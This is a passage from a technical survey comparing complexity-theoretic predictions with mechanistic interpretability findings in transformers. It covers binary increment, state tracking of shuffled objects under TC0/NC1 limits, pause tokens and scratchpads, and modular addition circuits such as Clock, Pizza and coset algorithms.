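A third resistant model fits the theory better. Its language requires the last symbol other than 2 to be a 0. This is a version of the "e" task from the previous section, which C-RASP cannot express. The model was still right on all the longer test strings, perhaps because the tests were too easy, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

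Repeated training runs also show that generalising and decompiling do not always occur together. When tokens could repeat but pairs could not, all ten copying models generalised and seven decompiled. On a task with three interleaved majority problems, two of ten models decompiled and none generalised. The two properties strongly tend to occur together in small models that each learned one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a short program, but suggest that it might contain short subprograms, possibly including induction heads, though they have not tested this.

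### Testing a logical specification

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), worked in the opposite direction. They started from a B-RASP specification and tested whether a trained model computes its intermediate steps. The task was to add 1 to a binary number. For each output bit, the specification has three variables:

1. The retrieved bit is the input bit in the same place.
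2. The carry is 1 if every bit to the right is 1.
3. The output is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1.

In 1011, for example, the second bit is 0 and both bits to its right are 1, so the carry and the output bit are both 1. The complete answer is 1100.

Lu and colleagues treated the specification as a causal hypothesis and tested it with the interchange interventions described earlier. For each variable, they searched a two-layer softmax model for a single direction whose value they could swap between inputs. With 16-bit numbers, the swaps had the predicted effect 98% of the time for the retrieved bit after the first attention block, 96% for the carry after the first MLP, and 97% for the output after the second MLP. Chance was 50%, and an untrained model did no better. When they changed the specification so that the output was the AND or the OR of the other two variables, swapping the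 output had the predicted effect only 52–54% of the time. Linear probes predicted all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the probes' directions worked only 68–82% of the time.

The scores also increased in the order the computation uses the variables. The model first memorised its training examples. Much later, the retrieved bit began to pass the test, followed by the carry and then the output, as accuracy on new numbers rose to nearly 100%.

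This is good evidence that the model represents the retrieved bit and the carry separately. The score for the output is weaker evidence, because the model has already computed the answer by the end of the last MLP, and almost any accurate model would have a direction that controls it. The test also doesn't show how the model computes the carry. An MLP processes each position separately, so attention must first collect information about the bits to the right. A head could attend to the nearest 0, as in a B-RASP program, or average over those bits to detect any 0s, as in C-RASP. The three variables are consistent with both methods, but a theorem about one would not cover the other.

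Lu and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of bits, from 8 to 24, so the experiment does not test length generalisation. The longest carries are also very rare, since only about one random number in a million ends in twenty 1s. The 24-bit model was trained on 25,000 random numbers and had perfect accuracy on another 25,000, but this is almost no evidence that it can carry across the whole number.

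## State tracking and the limits of constant depth

Lu and colleagues began with a specification from theory and looked for its steps in a trained model. Other researchers have done the same for state tracking, which means following a situation through a series of updates, such as working out what a variable holds after several lines of code or where the pieces stand after a list of chess moves. Theorists had designed algorithms for the hardest form of this task, and had worked out how many layers it probably needs, before anyone analyzed the internals of a language model trained on it.

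In the usual test case, five objects start in a row, each token specifies a way to reorder them, and the model has to give the final order.

### Why a fixed number of layers stays within TC0

A fixed-depth softmax transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0, unless it writes intermediate tokens. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) credit this theorem to Merrill and Sabharwal. They credit Chiang with extending it to precision that grows polynomially with $n$.

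Most operations that the proof must turn into Boolean circuits, such as multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed-width MLP, take only $c \log_2 n$ bits of input for some constant $c$. Each operation has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can store the answer for each input in a table.

Attention is harder because it adds up $n$ numbers. Their sum is at most about $n^{c+1}$, so the circuit can have one gate for each possible value $k$, which checks whether the sum is at least $k$. A majority gate can do this if bits with a higher place value connect to it several times. For 1,000 ten-bit numbers, this takes about a million gates, but they run in parallel, so they add only constant depth. The division in softmax involves just two sums, so another table can handle it.

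### Why five objects are enough

Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is NC1-complete, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it. Li, Guo and Andreas chose it as their model system in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) because its completeness lets it stand in for tasks such as simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions.

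The conversion works because shuffles can imitate logic gates. Let α be the shuffle that turns ABCDE into BCDEA, and let β turn ABCDE into CAEBD. To compute the AND of two bits $x$ and $y$, carry out four steps:

1. Apply α if $x = 1$.
2. Apply β if $y = 1$.
3. Undo α if $x = 1$.
4. Undo β if $y = 1$.

If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel and the order ends as ABCDE. If both are 1, the order changes to BCDEA, DBACE, EDBAC and finally DAECB. The final order therefore shows whether both bits were 1.

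The combined shuffle moves all five objects around a single loop, as α and β do, so it can be used in another AND once the places are relabelled. NOT takes only one extra shuffle. Each level of nesting makes the sequence about four times as long, so a Boolean circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of roughly $4^{c\log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$. The method fails with only four objects because, by the third level of nesting, the shuffles cancel whatever the inputs are.

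If a fixed-depth transformer of the type above could track five objects at every input length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no choice of weights lets such a transformer do this. This is a type C claim, but it depends on an unproven assumption.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

The limit disappears if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that this depth is enough for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states in which each token determines how every state changes. The construction relies on the model combining neighbouring updates before computing the state they will act on.

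To see this with shuffles, write each one as a five-digit code that gives the old place of the object now in each position. The code 21345 swaps the first two objects. To combine two codes, use the digits of the second to pick digits from the first. For example, 21345 followed by 13245 picks the first, third, second, fourth and fifth digits of 21345, which gives 23145. Eight swaps then take three rounds:

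| Round | Codes |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 21345, 12435, 13245, 12354 |
| 1 | 23145, 12453, 21435, 13254 |
| 2 | 23451, 24153 |
| 3 | 35214 |

The last code turns ABCDE into CEBAD, the same result as carrying out the eight swaps in order. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one round, so 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds.

In a transformer, each round needs about one layer. A head copies the code from 1, 2 or 4 positions back, and the MLP looks up the combination in a table. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the table has 14,400 entries, one for each pair of orders. All positions do this at the same time, so the transformer also computes the correct order after every shorter sequence. The method resembles the doubling in $k$-hop induction, with shuffles in place of pointers.

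If each round takes one layer, 12 layers could handle 4,096 shuffles and 20 layers could handle about a million. A large language model could therefore track five objects perfectly over its whole context without contradicting the conditional limit on constant depth.

### Shortcuts of constant depth

Some automata need even less depth. With three objects, every shuffle is a combination of flips, which swap the last two objects, and rotations, which move the first object to the end. A rotation that follows an odd number of flips has the same effect as a backward rotation made before those flips. A model can count the flips before each rotation, adding 1 to a total if the count is even and subtracting 1 if it is odd. It can then take the remainder of the total modulo 3. In the sequence rotate, flip, rotate, rotate, flip, rotate, the total is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$ and the number of flips is even,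 so the objects end where they started. Counting and taking remainders need only constant depth.

Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth suffices for every solvable automaton. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes splits such an automaton into memory units and modular counters, each depending only on the input and earlier parts. The automaton that tracks shuffles of five objects contains a part that cannot be split in this way.

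The number of layers in this construction does not depend on the input length $T$, but it grows roughly as $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states. For the six orders of three objects, that is about 93 layers if the hidden constant is 1, although counting flips and rotations directly should take far fewer. The MLP width includes a term proportional to $T$, so the weights change with the input length.

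*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a construction that works at every length with the same weights. It uses attention shared equally among the top-scoring positions and on the order of $\log n$ bits. One layer can remember the latest value written, and eight layers can count modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the automata these transformers can simulate are exactly the solvable ones. The paper also compares four kinds of update to variables in a program:

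| Update | Example | Constant-depth transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | softmax with fixed precision handles exactly this level |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | softmax with fixed precision except inside attention handles only part of this level |
| Change using the old value | `x = x + 5`, modulo a fixed number | hard attention with logarithmic precision handles exactly this level, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
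| Swap variables | `x, y = y, x` | none with logarithmic precision handles the whole level, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The limits in the first row depend on how the model rounds. A fixed-precision model that adds floating-point numbers from left to right can also handle some overwriting. It is still unknown which of these tasks a model with softmax attention and logarithmic precision can do, although this is the closest of the idealised models to a real transformer.

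### Two mechanisms in trained models

Li and colleagues tested which of these algorithms language models learn. They trained models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every shuffle. For each of several candidate algorithms, the researchers predicted what two tests would show if a model had learned it.

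One test changed the first shuffle in a sequence and then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. If a model combines shuffles in doubling rounds, information about the first shuffle moves towards the end in increasingly large steps, so the number of positions that must be restored to recover the original answer grows exponentially with each layer. The other test used linear probes to read the current order from each position. The share of positions where this works should double with each layer under the doubling method, but grow linearly if the model applies one shuffle per layer.

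Every model that Li and colleagues analysed in detail matched one of two patterns. Some matched the doubling method, which they call the associative algorithm. Others seemed to compute the parity of the order first, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it, and then work out the rest of the order by doubling. With five objects, parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders.

Several other observations support this second mechanism. In these models, some early heads attended mainly to odd shuffles, and probes could read the parity in much earlier layers than the full order. Restoring activations in the middle layers could recover everything about the right answer except its parity. For three objects, the six possible orders formed a triangular prism in the model's activations, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other.

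The two mechanisms also failed differently on longer sequences. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In the doubling models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below this level at the same length. In the parity models, accuracy on the order fell below it first. The doubling models usually generalized better to longer sequences, but accuracy generally dropped steeply not far beyond the training length.

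Training details determined which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the doubling method if they were pretrained on text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training data could switch the method. Training first on parity alone led models to the parity method, while training first on artificial documents with simple word statistics always led to doubling.

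No model seemed to use the constant-depth method for three objects, although weights that implement it exist. This is another case where B is little help in predicting what training will find. Surprisingly, the parity models learned parity on 100 tokens, while Altabaa and colleagues' models failed on 8 bits, possibly because Li and colleagues' models received the right answer after every shuffle, including the first few, where parity is easy.

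Theory had not predicted the parity mechanism, but the mechanism does not get around the depth limit. The shuffles α and β are both even, so Barrington's conversion can produce sequences in which every shuffle is even and parity carries no information.

Li and colleagues describe their test results as necessary but not sufficient evidence. The tests show when information reaches a position, but not how an MLP combines two shuffles. In the parity models, that step may depend partly on memorised cases. The results are strong evidence that these models don't process one shuffle per layer, but weaker evidence that their weights implement the construction in a form that would work at every length.

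### Harder tests in 2026

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, a benchmark with tasks for all four kinds of update. In its experiments, models with 275 million parameters trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and were tested on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting tasks at the training lengths. Those without position encodings failed as soon as the sequences got longer, and those with a common type of position encoding failed at roughly ten times the training length. Neither type fully learned the tasks with swaps, even at the training lengths.

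Doubling would need only eight rounds for 256 updates, so depth alone probably does not explain this. The training sequences gave the state only after the last update, which may have made a doubling circuit harder to find.

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that updates a fixed-size memory after each token, did much better. It generalised to 64,000 updates on every task without swaps and learned the swap task at the training lengths. One version, whose updates can also reverse the sign of stored values, still handled swaps at up to about ten times those lengths. That version can simulate every finite automaton even with fixed precision.

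The benchmark also tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on write-once and overwriting tasks, but fell to chance on the other two once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 bound cannot explain these failures, because it does not apply to models that write out their reasoning and does not rule out solving the task in which variables' new values depend on their old ones.

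### Pause tokens and written steps

Pause tokens are meaningless symbols, such as "...", added to the input to give a model more positions to compute in without adding sequential steps. London and Kanade proved that constant-depth transformers with polynomially many pause tokens and a width of order $\log n$ compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision.

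In this construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire in a Boolean circuit. One transformer layer copies values along the wires, and the next adds up the inputs at each gate, so two layers simulate one layer of gates. The position encodings contain the plan of the circuit. In an experiment, two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens but seemed unable to learn it without them.

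At constant precision, pause tokens provably add power if the weights may differ for each input length. Without pause tokens, a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the transformer, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. But a polynomial number of pause tokens would let a constant-depth model track five objects if and only if TC0 and NC1 turn out to be equal.

Written reasoning is more powerful because each new token can depend on the previous ones. A model that writes down the current order after each shuffle only has to apply the next shuffle to that order. According to earlier work that London and Kanade cite, transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many written tokens.

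Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved a limit on how short such reasoning can be. The task is to determine, given a string of bits and a position, whether the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string. At constant precision, an attention-only model of fixed depth and logarithmic width needs a number of scratchpad tokens that grows at least as a power of the input length $N$. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no scratchpad tokens.

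This lower bound requires no unproved assumption. If a model wrote $S$ tokens, a constant-depth circuit could check every possible sequence of $S$ tokens in parallel, using about $2^{O(S)}$ times a polynomial number of gates. Håstad proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need a number of gates exponential in some power of $N$ to compute parity. So $S$ must grow at least as fast as a power of $N$. The argument fails at logarithmic precision, because the circuit would then need majority gates, which make parity easy to compute.

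### Is TC0 still possibly equal to NC1?

The constructions in this section, the TC0 upper bound, and Barrington's theorem are all proved unconditionally. Only the impossibility results about state tracking depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in late 2026, so the status of that assumption needs checking.

Whether TC0 and NC1 differ still seems to be an open question. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed it as unsolved on 10 August 2026, and the November paper on StateBench still treats the separation as an assumption. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, none of which separates TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar separation for circuits that add and multiply, but Lance Fortnow explains in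 Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, with $c \approx 2.41$. For depth five and a million input bits, this is only about 1.2 million wires. But Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a slightly stronger result would separate TC0 from NC1: a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, holding for every $c > 1$ at all large enough depths.

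A direct approach would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size. Even at depth two, the best lower bounds stayed below $n^2$ gates for a decade, until *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised them to about $n^{2.5}$. Many standard lower-bound methods also probably cannot work for TC0. They would provide an efficient test to distinguish functions computed by TC0 circuits from random ones, but TC0 circuits can probably compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

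Another assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, has already failed. It held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with $n$ variables requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI found an algorithm that takes only $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This also refutes the hypothesis's strong form, which researchers had used to argue that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time. As Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The limits on fast attention may hold, but they need a different justification. The refutation has no direct bearing on whether TC0 equals NC1, which is a question about what constant-depth circuits can compute.

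### A depth bound without assumptions

The multi-layer theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu requires none of these assumptions. For any fixed number of layers $L$, a transformer with masking can compose $L$ functions in sequence only if its size $hmp$ grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. With one more layer, a far smaller model is enough.

The power shrinks so quickly as $L$ grows that the theorem does not restrict realistic models. The task also changes with $L$, and each version becomes easy with one extra layer, so the theorem does not identify a single task that is unsolvable with any constant number of layers. Five-object tracking would be such a task if TC0 and NC1 differ.

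The proof also depends on masking. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that similar bounds for transformers without masking would imply new lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits that existing methods cannot handle. Proving the result without masking, or without the assumption about TC0 and NC1, would require progress on Boolean circuits, which studying more trained transformers would not provide.

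## Modular addition and whether different models learn the same algorithm

When Li and colleagues trained models to track five shuffled objects, some models learned one mechanism and some learned another. Such differences limit what we can conclude from finding a circuit in one model, because the next model may have a different one. The universality hypothesis is that models trained on the same task learn the same features and circuits. Researchers have tested this most closely on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a modulus $n$. With $n = 12$, it works like a clock, where five hours after 10 is 3.

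### Adding angles on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model had four heads, 512 neurons and no layer normalisation, and its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs, but answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes over the training set.

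The trained model treats numbers as points on circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/n$.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the two angles, using the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This needs no further multiplication of activations, since it equals $\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$ and the factors that depend on $c$ are fixed weights.
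4. The model does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For example, take $3 + 6$ modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, the angles are 154° and 309°. They add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle for 2. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
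| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but also gives fairly high scores to two wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ between frequencies, so their high scores cancel in the sum. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would score the right answer only about 0.0015 above the closest wrong answers.

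Nanda and colleagues' model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Scores of the form above explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Others have since found the same features in different settings. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports this method of adding angles in a recurrent network. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer learned to assign values to variables and add them. A neuron in its second MLP almost exactly matched a formula that Gromov had derived for networks trained on addition alone.

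### Clock or pizza?

The multiplication in step 2 is hard to do without attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how far each model could depart from constant attention. They found that models with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings together before the MLP, use a different algorithm. They called this algorithm Pizza and the one described above Clock.

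Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line reveals the answer. The resulting scores are approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is small when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Modulo 7, both $1+1$ and $3+6$ equal 2. At frequency 1, Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while Pizza gives it 1 for $1+1$ but only 0.22 for $3+6$. At frequencies 2 and 3, the factor for $3+6$ is 0.90 and 0.62, so other circles can make up for the weak one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza model's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. A Clock model with three circles scored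 100%.

Models with weak attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with strong attention tended to learn Clock. Wider models needed stronger attention to learn Clock. But these two algorithms account for a minority of the models. By a strict test, 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest largely unexplained.

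Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza models differ at all. They start from earlier evidence that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts for that neuron. If the two shifts are equal, the expression depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum of their two points on the circle, as in Pizza. These sums fill a flat disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons of one frequency together keep both points separately, which gives the surface of a doughnut.

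Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then analysed one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock models and one of their Pizza models. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among neurons of the same frequency, so both contained the disc. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side contained the doughnut instead. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

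The measurements support this conclusion more strongly than the accompanying theorem does, because the theorem assumes a formula without products and so excludes Clock from the start. The two kinds of model still differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). Their Pizza model scored 0.17 and their Clock model 0.85. The two models share a hidden representation, but they don't seem to use it in the same way.

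### How ReLU neurons add angles

If a neuron receives only a sum of cosines, the products in step 2 must come from elsewhere, and the ReLU can supply them because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$ and the absolute value is not linear. Suppose a group of neurons has evenly spread shifts, and each neuron's output weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(wc + \phi_L + \phi_R)$. The $x$ half cancels when averaged over the group. The $|x|$ half gives exactly the Pizza scores, up to a constant, if the two shifts in each neuron are equal. If they are independent, the factor that depends on $a-b$ averages out and leaves the Clock scores.

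*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves the independent case for every odd prime modulus. If the shifts are random, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This is a claim of type B because it gives weights that work. Trained networks resemble the construction in at least one respect, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found evenly spread shifts within each frequency in wide two-layer networks. It also found that the learned features depend on the even part of the activation function, which for ReLU is $|x|/2$.

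### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element, with an identity and an inverse for every element. The shuffles of five objects form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. The network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and gives each answer $c$ the score

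$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. For shuffles, one can use the 5-by-5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. The score then counts how many objects $c$ puts in the same place as the right answer does. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

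Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups. In their main model for shuffles, an MLP with one hidden layer, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The more important was the counting representation above with one redundant dimension removed. But across 50 training runs on shuffles, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which models share general principles, from strong universality, in which models share specific features and circuits. They found evidence only for the weak form.

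In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 models on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. Most neurons responded almost identically to every shuffle within a coset, a set such as all shuffles that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

One neuron, for example, tests whether two shuffles together move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that object to some place $p$, and the second moves the object in some place $q$ to place 1. The combined shuffle passes the test exactly when $p = q$.

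| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $p$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of $q$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The contributions add up to zero only if the places match, so a positive sum rules out that move. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify any shuffle.

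Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a simple circuit for whether a shuffle is odd or even. The logits are not enough to distinguish the two accounts, because counting the tests on which $c$ agrees with the right answer gives the same number as the trace, so they intervened on the networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, for instance, reduced the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement, but theirs explains it, since a neuron only has to distinguish zero from nonzero sums.

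### Testing both accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier papers correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, a network for shuffling five objects contains five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and every shuffle permutes these points. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a complete circuit has at least 25 neurons. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size. The less common one needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

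Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for trained models. Their program builds an idealised model that follows the account exactly, then bounds how much the real model's logits can differ from the idealised ones. An input counts as correct only if the right answer's lead in the idealised model is larger than this bound.

Across 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects, proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 inputs. They gave no useful guarantee for many of the other networks, and inspection often revealed a reason, such as missing neurons for certain pairs of points.

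The 0% result doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues may, as they acknowledge, have been too pessimistic in translating the account into a proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a model that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions were weak evidence for cosets. Even after three detailed studies, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, all trained on a single group.

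### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a description general enough to cover every network trained on modular addition. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

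This does not work directly for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring points on one of the circles described earlier. A neuron with a given frequency is active only when the answer lies within a certain run. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so a few frequencies are enough to identify the answer.

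They proved that about $\log n$ random frequencies suffice. More precisely, $m$ frequencies separate the right answer from every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, six frequencies are enough, which is close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' model. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number only to 11. The theorem doesn't show that a network needs this many. A single frequency also gives the right answer, but by a very small margin.

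McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and a range of moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In most networks, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy, although later transformer layers needed a more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, networks were also more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

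This is the broadest evidence for universality on this task, but the concept of an approximate coset adds little to it. The definition allows runs of almost any length, and any ReLU neuron whose input follows a cosine wave is active on such a run. It is more informative that each neuron has one frequency and that a few frequencies suffice. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn cosets or approximate cosets for all groups, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles.

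### A theorem that predicts the features

These studies describe what networks learn. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, came closest to deriving it. The margin of a network is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score, on the input where this difference is smallest. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so Morwani and colleagues compare networks whose weights have the same total size. They proved that for a prime modulus $p$, every network that maximises the margin has two properties, provided that it has one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons with squared activations:

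- Each neuron uses a single frequency.
- Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in some neuron.

A neuron in this network adds $(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$ to the score of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are its weight vectors. Only the cross term $2u_a v_b w_c$ can match a sum to an answer. Averaged over all inputs, its contribution to the margin is at most proportional to

$$\sum_k |\hat u_k|\,|\hat v_k|\,|\hat w_k|,$$

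where $\hat u_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in $u$. Because each term multiplies three strengths, a neuron does best by concentrating on one frequency. If it divides each vector equally between two, it achieves $2 \times (1/\sqrt{2})^3$, or 71% as much.

The network as a whole has the largest margin when it uses all the frequencies equally. In the example modulo 7, using all three equally gives a margin of 3.5. Putting all the weight on frequency 1 would give a margin of only 1.13, because the two answers next to the correct one would score closest to it.

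The theorem is neither a construction nor a lower bound. Other weights also add correctly without single-frequency neurons, but with a smaller margin. The link to training comes from an earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues. If training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, then the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero. The result is therefore closest to a claim of type D, but it assumes that training finds the best solution. Its other assumptions also differ from the conditions under which Nanda and colleagues found their circuit:

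| | Theorem | Nanda and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | one hidden layer, no attention, no learned embedding | one-layer transformer with learned embeddings |
| Activation | $x^2$ | ReLU |
| Training data | all pairs | 30% of pairs |
| Penalty on weights | based on the cubes of the neurons' sizes, shrinking to zero | ordinary weight decay of fixed strength |
| Frequencies for $p = 113$ | all 56 | 5 |

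The last row shows the most serious mismatch. The transformer had 512 neurons, more than the 448 the theorem requires, yet it used less than a tenth of the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues showed that one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings use all the frequencies, and that adding either learned embeddings or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, though they don't know why.

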